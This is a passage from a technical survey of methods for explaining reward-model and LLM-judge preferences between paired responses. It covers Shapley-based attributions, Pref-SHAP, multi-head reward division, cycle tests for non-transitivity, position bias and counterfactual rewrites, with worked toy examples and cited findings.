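Both replies in another pair suggest pranks to play on a schoolmate, and LIME gives every listed word a negative weight. The paper concludes that the chosen reply won because its harm, tricking someone out of a wallet or phone, is less explicit than filling a locker with dog poop. But the weights of the ten words listed for each reply add up to roughly the same total, and the largest penalty falls on "gullible", which is in the chosen reply. The weights therefore do little to support the paper's explanation, which comes from reading the two replies.

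### Describing both responses by the same attributes

Every response has a length and a toxicity score, so features like these can be paired even when words can't. Write $h$ for the language model's representation of a response and $f_k$ for its measured features. Apart from a term for interactions, the margin in these feature-augmented models is

$$r(x,A) - r(x,B) = w^\top(h_A - h_B) + \sum_k c_k\,[f_k(A) - f_k(B)].$$

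If the weight on length were 0.01 per word, being 50 words longer would add 0.5 points to A's margin. This explanation of the margin includes the foil's own length, but it leaves the first term undivided. Since $h$ can also carry information about length, the 0.5 points may be only part of length's effect.

Most reward models have no separate features of this kind. A researcher can instead describe both responses by a list of attributes and train a simpler model to predict the reward model's behavior from the differences. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, did this with 84 annotated features, including measures of complexity, emotion, politeness and sycophancy. They trained a reward model 25 times on different samples of the same data to compare its performance on pairs it had and had not trained on. A small network then predicted the average probability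 that the reward models gave to the correct ranking, using the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's and information about the users and the language models.

SHAP values for this small network explain a comparison between the two responses, because the foil's features are already part of the input. But SHAP also compares the pair with 1,000 others, which it uses to fill in missing differences. The values therefore explain why the reward models ranked this pair correctly with more or less confidence than they ranked other pairs. To divide the predicted margin itself, one would use a baseline in which the two responses do not differ.

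In one of the two datasets, PRISM, the strongest factor was which language models had written the responses. When the reward models judged pairs they had not trained on, they also relied heavily on length and complexity, and did worse when the simpler response was better. On these unseen pairs, the small network explained 52% of the variation in PRISM and 38% in the other dataset. Verhoeven and colleagues caution that their results show associations, not causes.

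Using only differences also loses information. In the toy model, adding a source raises the score of a correct short answer by 2 but doesn't change the score of a wrong short answer. Both pairs have the same attribute differences, so a model that receives only the differences must predict the same margin for both.

Another difficulty is choosing the attributes. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) learns them from the data. It subtracts one response's embedding from the other's and trains a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This network rebuilds each difference from a few features, here about four from a list of 32. A language model then describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", and a regression estimates how the feature relates to people's choices, holding the difference in length constant.

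The method explains annotators' choices, but a researcher could use a reward model's margins instead. The features predicted annotators' choices with an average score of 0.672, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.766 for a reward model. In 60.4% of the pairs tested, at least one of the four active features matched the annotator's written explanation, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features chosen at random.

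The features can describe only differences between the paired responses. If both responses in every pair expressed secular values, the data could not reveal a preference between secular and traditional values. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. An auditor who used their method on the toy responses might therefore miss correctness, the attribute that matters most there.

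### Pref-SHAP

Once two items have the same list of features, we need a rule for dividing the preference between them. Hu, Chau and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values*, developed one called Pref-SHAP. It starts from a function $g(a, b)$ that measures how strongly item $a$ is preferred to item $b$, with $\sigma(g(a,b))$ as the probability that $a$ wins. The function is skew-symmetric, which means that swapping the items reverses its sign:

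$$g(a, b) = -g(b, a).$$

The Bradley-Terry model is the special case $g(a,b) = f(a) - f(b)$, where $f$ is a utility function that gives each item one number.

Joining the two items into one list of features and applying SHAP to $g$ gives each feature two attributions, one for each item. To calculate them, SHAP removes, say, the first item's speed while keeping the second's, and the result can depend on which item comes first. When Hu and colleagues tried this on artificial data, the same feature had very different average attributions in the two positions, and averaging the two did not rank the features correctly by importance.

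Pref-SHAP removes the same feature from both items at once. For a set $S$ of features to keep, its value function is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[g\big((a_S, X_{\bar S}),\,(b_S, X'_{\bar S})\big)\big],$$

where $X_{\bar S}$ and $X'_{\bar S}$ are replacements for the missing features, which the method draws separately for each item to fit the features it keeps. The usual Shapley formula then divides the credit. When $S$ is empty, $g$ compares two random items, and skew-symmetry makes the average zero. The attributions therefore add up to the whole of $g(a,b)$, and swapping the items reverses all their signs.

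Pref-SHAP can give credit to an attribute that the two items share. A and B1 are both sourced and long, but B1 is wrong. Suppose that half of all responses have each attribute, independently of the others. If we know only that A is correct and B1 is wrong, A's expected lead is 3 points: 2 for correctness, plus half of the 2 points that a source adds to a correct response. If we also know that both are sourced, the expected lead rises to 4. If we know only that both are sourced, the expected lead is 0. The source thus adds 1 point when it comes after correctness and 0 when it comes before, so it gets the average, 0.5, and correctness gets the other 3.5. With B1 as the reference, correctness got all 4. Pref-SHAP credits the source because a source makes correctness worth more in the model, even though A and B1 don't differ in having one.

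Hu and colleagues argue that applying SHAP to a utility function "only explains the utility but not the mechanism of eliciting preferences itself". A utility function puts all items in one order, so it can't represent preferences that form a cycle. It can also miss a feature that matters only when an item is compared with certain others. Hu and colleagues tested how well a general preference model and a utility model predicted the outcomes in five datasets, and compared explanations of the two models for the first three datasets in the table. The accuracy figures below use the same scale from 0.5 to 1, and a rankability of 1 would mean that one order fits all the results.

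| Dataset | Comparisons | Rankability | General model | Utility model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial contests | 40,000 | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Chameleon fights | 106 | 0.24 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Pokémon battles | 60,000 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Tennis matches | 95,359 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Fashion website clicks | 85,144 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

In the artificial contests, each item belonged to one of three groups, and a different feature decided the winner for each pairing of groups. Pref-SHAP identified the deciding feature in contests between the first two groups, while SHAP on the utility model did not. For the Pokémon battles, Pref-SHAP found that both speed and type mattered, while SHAP on the utility model found only type. Pref-SHAP also found that chameleons with longer jaws than their opponents tended to lose, which an earlier Bradley-Terry analysis had not reported. That result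 is based on only 106 fights between 35 animals. The tennis results are weaker still because the model predicts winners only slightly better than chance, so the explanation of Novak Djokovic's defeats is hard to trust.

These experiments support general preference models more than they support a new way of explaining them. For a utility model, Pref-SHAP's value function separates into one part for each item:

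$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = a_S] - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = b_S].$$

The Pref-SHAP values are then the SHAP values for $a$ minus those for $b$. Hu and colleagues explained the utility model this way. The two sets of explanations differed because the models differed.

A scalar reward model is a utility model by construction, so subtracting SHAP values captures everything about how it compares two responses. The argument of Hu and colleagues still gives reason to doubt that such a model represents annotators well, and it applies directly to judges that read both responses together. But Pref-SHAP doesn't solve the matching problem for free text. It can compare two chameleons by jaw length because both have one, but the 120th words of two answers don't correspond, so removing them doesn't remove the same thing from both.

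### Dividing the margin among reward heads

A reward model with several heads, each of which predicts one kind of rating, provides its own list of shared attributes. In ArmoRM, the weights on the 19 ratings depend only on the prompt, so they are the same for both responses. If $g_i(x)$ is the weight on rating $i$ and $r'_i$ is that rating after the correction for verbosity, the margin is

$$R(x,A) - R(x,B) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big[r'_i(x,A) - r'_i(x,B)\big].$$

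For example, if the weights were 0.7 for correctness and 0.3 for helpfulness, and A rated 1 point higher on correctness and 2 points higher on helpfulness, correctness would contribute 0.7 points to the score difference and helpfulness 0.6. This division is exact. Because the score is linear in the ratings, it also matches the Shapley values with the foil's ratings as the reference.

This structure need not make a reward model less accurate. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its underlying network.

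The correction for verbosity makes the list harder to read. It subtracts a multiple $\lambda_i$ of the verbosity rating from each rating, so in terms of the original ratings the margin is

$$\sum_i g_i\,\Delta r_i - \Big(\sum_i g_i \lambda_i\Big)\,\Delta r_{\text{verbose}},$$

where $\Delta$ means A's rating minus the foil's. A report could hide the penalty inside the other ratings or show it as a separate item, and the same margin would look different. Wang and colleagues chose the multiples so that the corrected ratings did not correlate with verbosity on one dataset, UltraFeedback. On other responses, some correlation may remain.

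The division also doesn't explain the ratings themselves. If A won because it led by 1 on correctness, we still don't know why it got the higher correctness rating. The head is named after what annotators rated, but the network may predict their ratings from a confident tone or a familiar format. All of ArmoRM's heads use the same internal state, so one such cue could raise several ratings and appear in the list as several separate advantages. The reward model in *IntelliAsk* (2026) gives each head its own layers for processing the response, so its heads can use different parts of the text. With either model, explaining a difference in one head's ratings still requires comparing two free texts.

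### How the unit limits what we can find

Suppose a user asks, "Which is larger, Jupiter or Saturn?" One response is "Jupiter is larger than Saturn" and the other is "Saturn is larger than Jupiter". The reward model scores the first, which is correct, 4 points above the second.

If the units are words, the two responses contain the same five. Masking each response separately can still account for the 4 points, because the reward model's score depends on word order, but it assigns those points to words that appear in both responses. Since these sentences are the same length, we could also swap words position by position. If the two resulting sentences, "Saturn is larger than Saturn" and "Jupiter is larger than Jupiter", received equal scores, the first and last words would get 2 points each. This finds the right positions but relies on scores for sentences nobody would write.

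If the units are length, politeness and toxicity, the responses don't differ at all, and the whole 4-point margin remains unexplained. Adding correctness to the list accounts for all of it. But the correct response also starts with the planet that the user named first. A reward model that merely favored the first option in a question would produce the same ranking, and an auditor whose list included correctness but not word order would attribute the margin to correctness.

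He and colleagues similarly object that the broad attributes in fixed lists can miss specific behaviors and preferences that nobody thought to include. Their explainer, which writes its own descriptions, could propose either "identifies the larger planet correctly" or "begins with the first option in the question". Both descriptions fit this pair, so choosing between them requires new responses, such as the same two answers to "Which is larger, Saturn or Jupiter?"

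## Judges that read both responses together

A scalar reward model gives "Jupiter is larger than Saturn" the same score whichever response we compare it with. A judge that reads both responses at once has the foil in its input, so a different foil can change how it assesses the same response.

### How a joint judge differs from two separate scores

Write $g(x; a, b)$ for the log-odds that a judge prefers response $a$, listed first, to response $b$, listed second. For a scalar model, the Bradley-Terry formula gives

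$$g(x; a, b) = r(x, a) - r(x, b).$$

If we edit $a$ into $a'$, the log-odds change by $r(x, a') - r(x, a)$, whatever the foil. This may not hold for a joint judge. Suppose one favors a correct response over a wrong one by 4 points of log-odds. Length affects its judgment only when the two are equally correct, and then it favors the longer one by 1 point. Shortening response A lowers its log-odds by 1 point against B4, which is also correct, but has no effect against B1, which is wrong. How much A's length matters to this judge therefore depends on the foil.

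Real judges do react to the other responses they see. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, asked six language models to rate short factual answers from 1 to 5. Each judge rated the same answer both alone and with six simulated people's answers in the prompt. On questions about common misconceptions, Mistral 7B tended to rate an answer higher when the six other answers were all correct and lower when they were all wrong. Four judges, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, showed the opposite pattern, and Qwen2.5 7B barely changed. The judges graded answers rather than choosing between them, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about pairwise verdicts.

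In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) came closer to changing a foil. They had two Llama 3 models rank three responses, then replaced one response and had the models rank the new set. The order of the two remaining responses, which would never change under a scalar model, reversed in 7.1% to 17.0% of cases, depending on the model and the position of the replaced response.

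However, some reversals may be noise. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), GPT-4.1 compared two models' responses to 500 prompts, and an unchanged rerun gave a different outcome on 21.2% of the prompts, though the overall result moved by only about one point. An experimenter should therefore repeat the original comparison before attributing a reversal to a new foil.

### The cycle test

The cycle condition from *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* tests whether scalar scores could reproduce a judge's comparisons exactly. For three responses, the log-odds must sum to zero around the cycle:

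$$g(a, b) + g(b, c) + g(c, a) = 0.$$

Scalar scores always pass this test, because each score appears in the sum around a cycle once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Conversely, if every cycle sums to zero, we can set one response's score to 0 and find the others by adding log-odds along any path of comparisons, since all paths give the same answer. The test assumes that swapping the order of the two responses only flips the sign of $g$.

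The imaginary judge fails. It favors A over B1 by 4 points. B1 and B3 are both wrong, but B1 is longer, so the judge favors it over B3 by 1. Scalar scores would then put A ahead of B3 by 5, but the judge favors A by only 4, so the sum around the cycle is $4 + 1 - 4 = 1$.

An example in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* shows what can happen if a developer fits scalar scores anyway. Call the responses C, D and E.

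| Comparison | Log-odds | Chance of preferring the first |
|---|---|---|
| C over D | 0.4 | 60% |
| D over E | 2.0 | 88% |
| C over E | 0.4 | 60% |

The cycle sum is $0.4 + 2.0 - 0.4 = 2.0$. Scalar scores would fit only if C beat E 92% of the time. If the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives C about 0.98, D about 1.11 and E 0. This ranks D above C, although C wins most comparisons with D, so an explanation of these scores would describe a preference that the judge doesn't have.

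C, D and E still have a consistent order, since C usually beats both of the others and D usually beats E. So a judge can fail the test without having circular preferences. Any judge that does have them will fail, because all three terms are then positive. Noise aside, counts of circular preferences therefore understate how often scalar scores get the size of a preference wrong.

Human votes also fail the test, but by a small margin. In the same paper's analysis of 15,001 votes between 32 language models in the public chatbot arena, cycles accounted for 4.2% of the squared log-odds, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise (p = 0.008). These votes were pooled from many people and prompts, which can create cycles that no individual voter has. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) makes a similar point about language models, whose repeated answers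 may come from several orderings that are each consistent.

### How often judges have circular preferences

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis et al., 2025) uses two OpenAI models to compare responses to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark. The responses came from four sets of three language models, some close in ability and some far apart. The paper averages each judge's preferences over both orders of presentation. GPT-4-Turbo violated transitivity on 4.0% of instructions when the three models were far apart and on 8.5% when they were close.

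Other measurements used different material. Tripathi and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts with several responses each. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 30 documents, with eight summaries per document. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested judges on long answers to questions.

| Source | Judge | Non-transitive cases |
|---|---|---|
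| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | 7.6% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 10.8% |
| Gupta and Kumar | four judges, on coherence | 0.8–4.1% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Llama-4 | 12.2% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% |

These judges are now old, and the tests differ too much to rank them across rows. Gupta and Kumar found cycles in only 0.8% to 4.1% of sets of three summaries, but a third to a half of the documents had at least one cycle, because each document's eight summaries form 56 such sets. For Llama 3.1 70B, the judge with the lowest rate, cycles scattered at random would affect about 36% of documents, close to the actual 33%. For Mistral Small, with a rate of 4.1%, random scatter would affect about 90% of documents, but only half had cycles,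 and in one document 30% of the sets were cycles. Mistral Small's inconsistency is concentrated in certain documents, perhaps those whose summaries are hard to tell apart.

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) also counted cases where a judge called A equal to B and B equal to C but not A equal to C. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, 15.2% of sets of five responses contained at least one violation of transitivity, and most violations across their tests involved ties. The usual procedure records a tie whenever the two orders of presentation give different verdicts. When the researchers instead added the judge's probabilities from both orders, the share fell to 4.4%.

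### The order of presentation

Suppose a judge's log-odds favor A by 1.5 when A comes first, and favor the foil by 0.5 when the foil comes first. The judge picks whichever response it reads first. If position simply adds a fixed bonus, we can remove it by taking half the difference between the two orders:

$$m(a, b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[g(a, b) - g(b, a)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[1.5 - (-0.5 + 1.0)\big] = 0.5.$$

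When A comes first, it leads by 1.5, of which 0.5 comes from content and 1.0 is a bonus for coming first. In the second order, the foil gets that bonus and leads by 0.5, despite a deficit of 0.5 on content.

The bonus varies greatly between judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, showing each pair of responses in both orders. The win rate for one position differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B. Reasoning models and the most capable models generally had less bias, but some newer small models still had a lot. *BayesJudge* (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 compare summaries and classed 908 of the results as biased. The model chose the second summary in both orders in 794 of these, and the first in both orders in only one. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*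 (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini picked the same position in both orders for 78.7% of pairs of long texts.

Random error can also make two verdicts disagree. If a judge picks the response it favors with probability $p$ each time, its verdicts disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is never more than 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) applies this bound to a panel of judges, in which reversing the order of the responses changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. Random error alone can't explain that rate, although the rates for some individual judges were below 50%.

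When the order of the responses decides the verdict, an explanation that cites only the content of the winning response is wrong. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found that such verdicts are also poor indicators of quality. The four judges agreed with the reference answer on 60–69% of the pairs where order made no difference, but on only 47–51% of those where it did.

Xu and colleagues found circular preferences even on instructions where reversing the order of the responses never changed which one GPT-4-Turbo favored, so position bias doesn't explain every cycle. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced its position bias but made non-transitive preferences more common.

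### Rankings against a fixed opponent

To save money, benchmarks such as AlpacaEval compare every language model with one fixed opponent, whose responses become the foils for the whole ranking. Xu and colleagues used each of 20 models as the opponent in turn. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% of the models had the same rank in any two rankings.

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 22 models, 750 prompts, five judges and about 866,000 comparisons. The test measured how well each fixed-opponent ranking agreed with human rankings, using a correlation that equals 1 when two orders are identical. For a given judge, the correlation was 0.18 to 0.31 higher with the best opponent than with the worst. When the judges compared all pairs of models instead, the correlation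 was 0.18 higher for the best judge than for the worst, so the choice of opponent mattered at least as much as the choice of judge.

The strongest and weakest models made the worst opponents. OpenAI's o3, for example, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those results did not help rank the other models. This would happen even if the judge used scalar scores, so a change in ranking doesn't prove that the foil altered the judge's assessment of each response. But an extreme foil is uninformative if we record only which response won, because nearly any response beats a terrible one.

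### Distracting features

Tripathi and colleagues tested whether comparing responses makes judges more easily swayed by style. They recorded which of two MT-Bench responses each of four judges preferred, then told another language model to make the losing response sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its facts. The rewriting reversed about 35% of preferences when the judges compared the responses directly, but only about 9% when they scored each response separately from 1 to 7.

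Separate scores might be too coarse to register small changes. When two responses followed their instructions equally well, the judges gave them the same score in 85–93% of cases but declared a tie in only 2–7% of direct comparisons. Another experiment suggests that this is not the full explanation. Tripathi and colleagues paired a response that obeyed three formatting instructions with an assertive one that broke some of them. Direct comparisons became much less accurate when the assertive response broke only one or two instructions, while separate scoring remained about as accurate.

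The higher reversal rate doesn't show that assertiveness counts for more against some foils than others, because a scalar model with a fixed bonus for assertiveness would also reverse its close preferences and keep the rest. To test for foil-specific effects, an experimenter would have to make the same edit to one response and measure the change in log-odds against several foils.

Scoring responses separately also has weaknesses. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites earlier findings that it is easier to fool with adversarial responses and agrees less well with people. Order can also affect separate scores. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), reordering the items in the scoring rubric changed the top-ranked candidate on 15–41% of prompts.

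### Which explanation methods carry over

Shapley values with the foil as the reference still work if we keep the foil in the prompt as the opponent. Let $v(S) = m(z_S, b)$, where $z_S$ is the same composite of A and the foil as for a scalar model. When $S$ is empty, the judge compares the foil with itself and $m$ is zero, so the attributions add up to $m(a, b)$. For the imaginary judge with B3 as the foil, correctness adds 4 points if it comes before length and 3 if it comes after, while length adds 1 point if it comes first and 0 if it comes second. Averaging over the two orders gives correctness 3.5 points and length 0.5.

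Gradients are more informative for a joint judge than for a scalar model, because the foil can affect how the network processes A's words. Two foils can therefore produce different heat maps for the same response. Rewriting A and running the judge again also works, but the result applies only to the foil in the prompt. All these methods require running the judge with the responses in both orders, and repeating the runs if its output varies.

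Methods that explain each response separately and subtract the results don't carry over to these judges, which may not produce separate scores. For the same reason, we can't divide the margin exactly among ratings, as we can with ArmoRM. Pref-SHAP explains the preference between two items directly, so it avoids this problem, but it still needs features that both responses share. We also can't infer why A beat B2 from explanations of A against B1 and B1 against B2, because the log-odds for those two comparisons may not sum to the log-odds of A over B2.

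Asking the same judge to grade each response alone may not solve this, because the grades may not match the preference that needs explaining. In *TrustJudge*, grades on a five-point scale conflicted with direct comparisons in 23–37% of pairs, including pairs where only one method produced a tie. Finer scoring reduced this to 15–29%. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when six language models estimated how much a user would pay for flights, apartments and hotels. The difference between a model's separate valuations of two options often did not match its direct estimate of the price change that would make them equally attractive.

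An auditor can use the cycle test to decide how much foil-specific work is necessary. If the sums for a prompt's responses are no larger than repeated runs would produce by chance, scalar scores are a good description of the judge's preferences among those responses, and the auditor can explain the margins between the scores. If the sums are larger, each foil needs its own explanation.

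## Counterfactual explanations made by rewriting responses

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have altered the outcome. Unlike an attribution, it doesn't divide the score margin among features of the response. Anyone with access to the reward model can check it by rewriting the response and seeing whether it still beats the foil.

### The smallest change that alters a decision

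Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed this kind of explanation for people affected by automated decisions. In their example, a bank tells a rejected applicant that their income was £30,000 and that they would have received the loan if it had been £45,000. The applicant learns what to change without having to understand the model.

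To find a counterfactual for an input $x$, they search for a new input $x'$ that minimizes

$$\lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x').$$

Here $f$ is the model, $y'$ is the desired output, and $d$ measures the distance between the two inputs. The second term keeps the change small. The researchers increase $\lambda$ until the new output is close enough to $y'$.

A Bradley-Terry reward model has no natural target score, but the foil provides one. If response A beat response B, an edited version A′ is a counterfactual when

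$$r(x, A') < r(x, B).$$

The distance function $d$ determines which change counts as smallest. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They looked for the smallest change that would give each student an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With ordinary squared distance, the nearest counterfactual had an impossible grade average of 8.4, because grades vary over a much narrower range than exam scores, so even an unrealistic change in grades counted as small. After they adjusted the distance for how widely each feature varies, the nearest counterfactual had a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1.

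Texts have no obvious equivalent of this adjustment. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) treats an edit as more minimal if it preserves more of the original text, but notes that such an edit isn't necessarily the smallest possible. In practice, a textual counterfactual is a fairly small edit that changed the model's judgment.

A semifactual is a change that would not have altered the outcome. *"Even if" Explanations* (Aryal and Keane, 2023) gives the example of telling a rejected loan applicant that the bank would have refused them even if they had doubled their stated income. It also describes an experiment by Rachel McCloy and Ruth Byrne about a man who had an allergic reaction to an ice-cream sundae. People saw his choice as more of a cause of the reaction when they read that he would have been fine with another dessert, and as less of a cause when they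 read that he would have reacted even to the banana split.

### Fifteen ways to rewrite a response

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues applied both ideas to reward models in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*. Their method needs only the reward model's scores, so it works on any model that can score a response.

The researchers began with 15 attributes: avoiding the question, appropriateness, assertiveness, clarity, coherence, complexity, correctness, engagement, harmlessness, helpfulness, informativeness, neutrality, relevance, sensitivity and verbosity. To compile the list, they asked GPT-4o what might explain the preferences in a sample of pairs, grouped similar answers and compared the result with the attributes in existing datasets.

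For each pair, GPT-4o then rewrote the responses in two steps. It first saw the prompt, both responses and their scores, and picked out the words in one response that were relevant to each attribute. It then rewrote that response once per attribute, making changes around those words. It made the chosen response worse and the rejected one better, which gave 30 rewrites per pair. The reward model scored each rewrite, and the researchers compared that score with the score of the other original response. A rewrite was a counterfactual if it flipped the preference and a semifactual if it didn't, including when the scores were tied.

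In one example, a user asked for advice about school exams. When GPT-4o rewrote the chosen response to be vaguer, its score fell but stayed above the other response's. When GPT-4o rewrote it to encourage cheating, its score fell below the other response's.

In the second step, GPT-4o was also instructed to make the rewritten response worse (or better) than the other response overall. A rewrite labeled "clarity" may therefore have become less accurate too. GPT-4o also had the other response as input, so pairing the same text with a different response could lead to different rewrites.

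In one test on short, helpful conversations, the researchers dropped the instruction to change only the relevant words. The share of pairs with at least one semifactual for each response fell from 74% to 13%, presumably because the larger rewrites flipped nearly every preference.

### How often the rewrites flip a preference

Jiang and colleagues compared their method with Polyjuice, an older tool that generates variations of a text using a small language model, and with a baseline in which GPT-4o made random changes without a list of attributes. Each method produced 15 rewrites per response. The test used 150 pairs from each of three datasets: HelpSteer2 and the "harmless" and "helpful" parts of HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences from Anthropic. The reward models were two versions of a DeBERTa model, v1 and v2, and a larger model called Pythia.

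The table gives the share of pairs for which each method found at least one counterfactual.

| Dataset | Method | For the chosen response | For the rejected response | For both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Polyjuice | 74% | 40% | 26% |
| Harmless | Random rewriting | 64% | 38% | 22% |
| Harmless | 15 attributes | 76% | 85% | 69% |
| Helpful | Polyjuice | 97% | 14% | 13% |
| Helpful | Random rewriting | 84% | 23% | 21% |
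| Helpful | 15 attributes | 81% | 98% | 80% |
| HelpSteer2 | Random rewriting | 86% | 5% | 4% |
| HelpSteer2 | 15 attributes | 83% | 39% | 33% |

For the chosen responses, random changes worked about as well as changes based on the attributes, since almost any careless edit makes a good answer worse. The attribute method did much better on the rejected responses, which had to improve. But the baselines had no instruction to improve the responses, so the comparison shows the value of giving GPT-4o a direction for its edits, not of using these 15 attributes.

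The low figures for HelpSteer2 probably have two causes. Its responses were about 800 words long, so an edit around a few words changed little. The researchers also kept only pairs in which annotators rated one response higher on all five scales, and a much weaker response needs more than one improvement to win.

GPT-4o could not determine in advance which edits would flip the preference. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) suggests that a language model used as a judge would do no better when explaining its own verdicts. When asked for a counterfactual to their own predictions, leading models nearly always produced edits that changed the prediction but were much larger than necessary. When asked for a minimal edit, they usually produced one that left the prediction unchanged. Edits that a judge proposes therefore need to be checked like any others, by running the judge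 on the edited text.

### What a flip rate measures

Jiang and colleagues summarized a reward model's behavior with a preference flip rate for each attribute, the share of pairs in which the rewrite for that attribute flipped the preference. They sampled 500 pairs from each dataset, kept those on which all three reward models agreed, and gave all three the same rewrites.

They then ranked the attributes by flip rate and calculated how strongly the models' rankings correlated.

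| Models compared | Harmless, chosen | Harmless, rejected | Helpful, chosen | Helpful, rejected | HelpSteer2, chosen | HelpSteer2, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 and v2 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| v1 and Pythia | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| v2 and Pythia | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

The rankings mostly agree, but v2's differs on the harmless dataset when GPT-4o makes the chosen responses worse. In that case, v2 is most sensitive to harmlessness, sensitivity, neutrality and whether the response avoids the question. It is also the only one of the three models trained on this dataset, which gives some reason to trust the method.

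Jiang and colleagues concluded that an attribute's flip rate depends on the dataset as well as the model. It also depends on whether GPT-4o rewrites the chosen or the rejected response. For a given model and dataset, the attribute rankings from the two had a correlation of only 0.03 to 0.49.

The toy model shows one reason for this. Removing A's source lowers its score from 5 to 3. A then loses to B4, which scored 4, but still beats B2, which scored 2. The edit and its effect on the score are the same in both cases, and only the foil differs. In general, if an edit costs A $\delta$ points and A's original margin is $m$, the preference flips only when

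$$\delta > m.$$

A flip rate is the share of pairs that meet this condition, so it depends on both the model's sensitivity to an attribute and the size of the original margins.

| Edit to A | Points lost | Against B1 (margin 4) | Against B2 (margin 3) | Against B3 (margin 5) | Against B4 (margin 1) | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make it wrong | 4 | tie | flips | holds | flips | 50% |
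| Remove the source | 2 | holds | holds | holds | flips | 25% |
| Shorten it | 1 | holds | holds | holds | tie | 0% |

Length has a flip rate of zero, although it adds a point to every long response. If all the foils were like B4, correctness and the source would both have a flip rate of 100%. If they were all like B3, every rate would be zero.

The margin can even change which attribute has the higher flip rate. Suppose that removing attribute P always lowers the score by 2 points, while removing attribute Q lowers it by 5 points in half of the responses and has no effect in the rest. With margins of 1, the flip rate is 100% for P and 50% for Q. With margins of 3, it drops to zero for P and stays at 50% for Q.

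This makes some of the study's comparisons hard to interpret. For the rejected responses in HelpSteer2, Pythia's flip rates were much higher than the other models' on every attribute. Jiang and colleagues describe Pythia as more sensitive, but its margins may have been smaller relative to the effects of the edits. In another example, a user wants to know who owns a phone number, and both v1 and v2 preferred a response that withheld private information. The five rewrites that lowered v1's score the most all flipped its preference, but only two of v2's top five did. Jiang and colleagues conclude that v2's preference had a more trustworthy basis. The number of flips is weak evidence for this, because v2 may have started with a larger margin. The attributes behind the largest score drops are better evidence, since v2's top five included harmlessness and helpfulness while v1's included appropriateness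 and assertiveness.

Semifactuals have a similar problem. Jiang and colleagues, relying partly on McCloy and Byrne's experiment, label an attribute "weakly relevant" to a preference if changing it doesn't flip the preference. By that rule, A's source is weakly relevant to its win over B2, although it accounts for 2 of the 3 points in the margin. The label is reasonable if someone asks what would have made A lose, but not if they ask why A was 3 points ahead. An auditor can avoid the confusion by reporting the average change in score next to each flip rate, along with the typical margin.

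For a developer who uses best-of-n sampling, however, flips may be what matters, because only the ranking of the responses affects which one is selected. The flip rate is then informative if the foils come from the same language model and prompts as the developer's own candidates.

We can also use the original response as the foil. While studying the harmless dataset, Jiang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o often made replies such as "What do you mean?" less appropriate by inserting "the hell". They collected 110 of these rewrites and compared each with its original. Pythia scored the rude version higher in 75% of cases, v2 in 56% and v1 in 51%. Two larger and more accurate models did so in 30% and 15%. This comparison has no earlier margin to overcome, so even a small effect of rudeness decides the result.

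### RewardExplainer: testing a behavior in both directions

He and colleagues also compare each rewrite with its original, but they test the behaviors that RewardExplainer describes instead of a fixed list of attributes. They call these behaviors mechanisms. One example is restating an equation before solving it.

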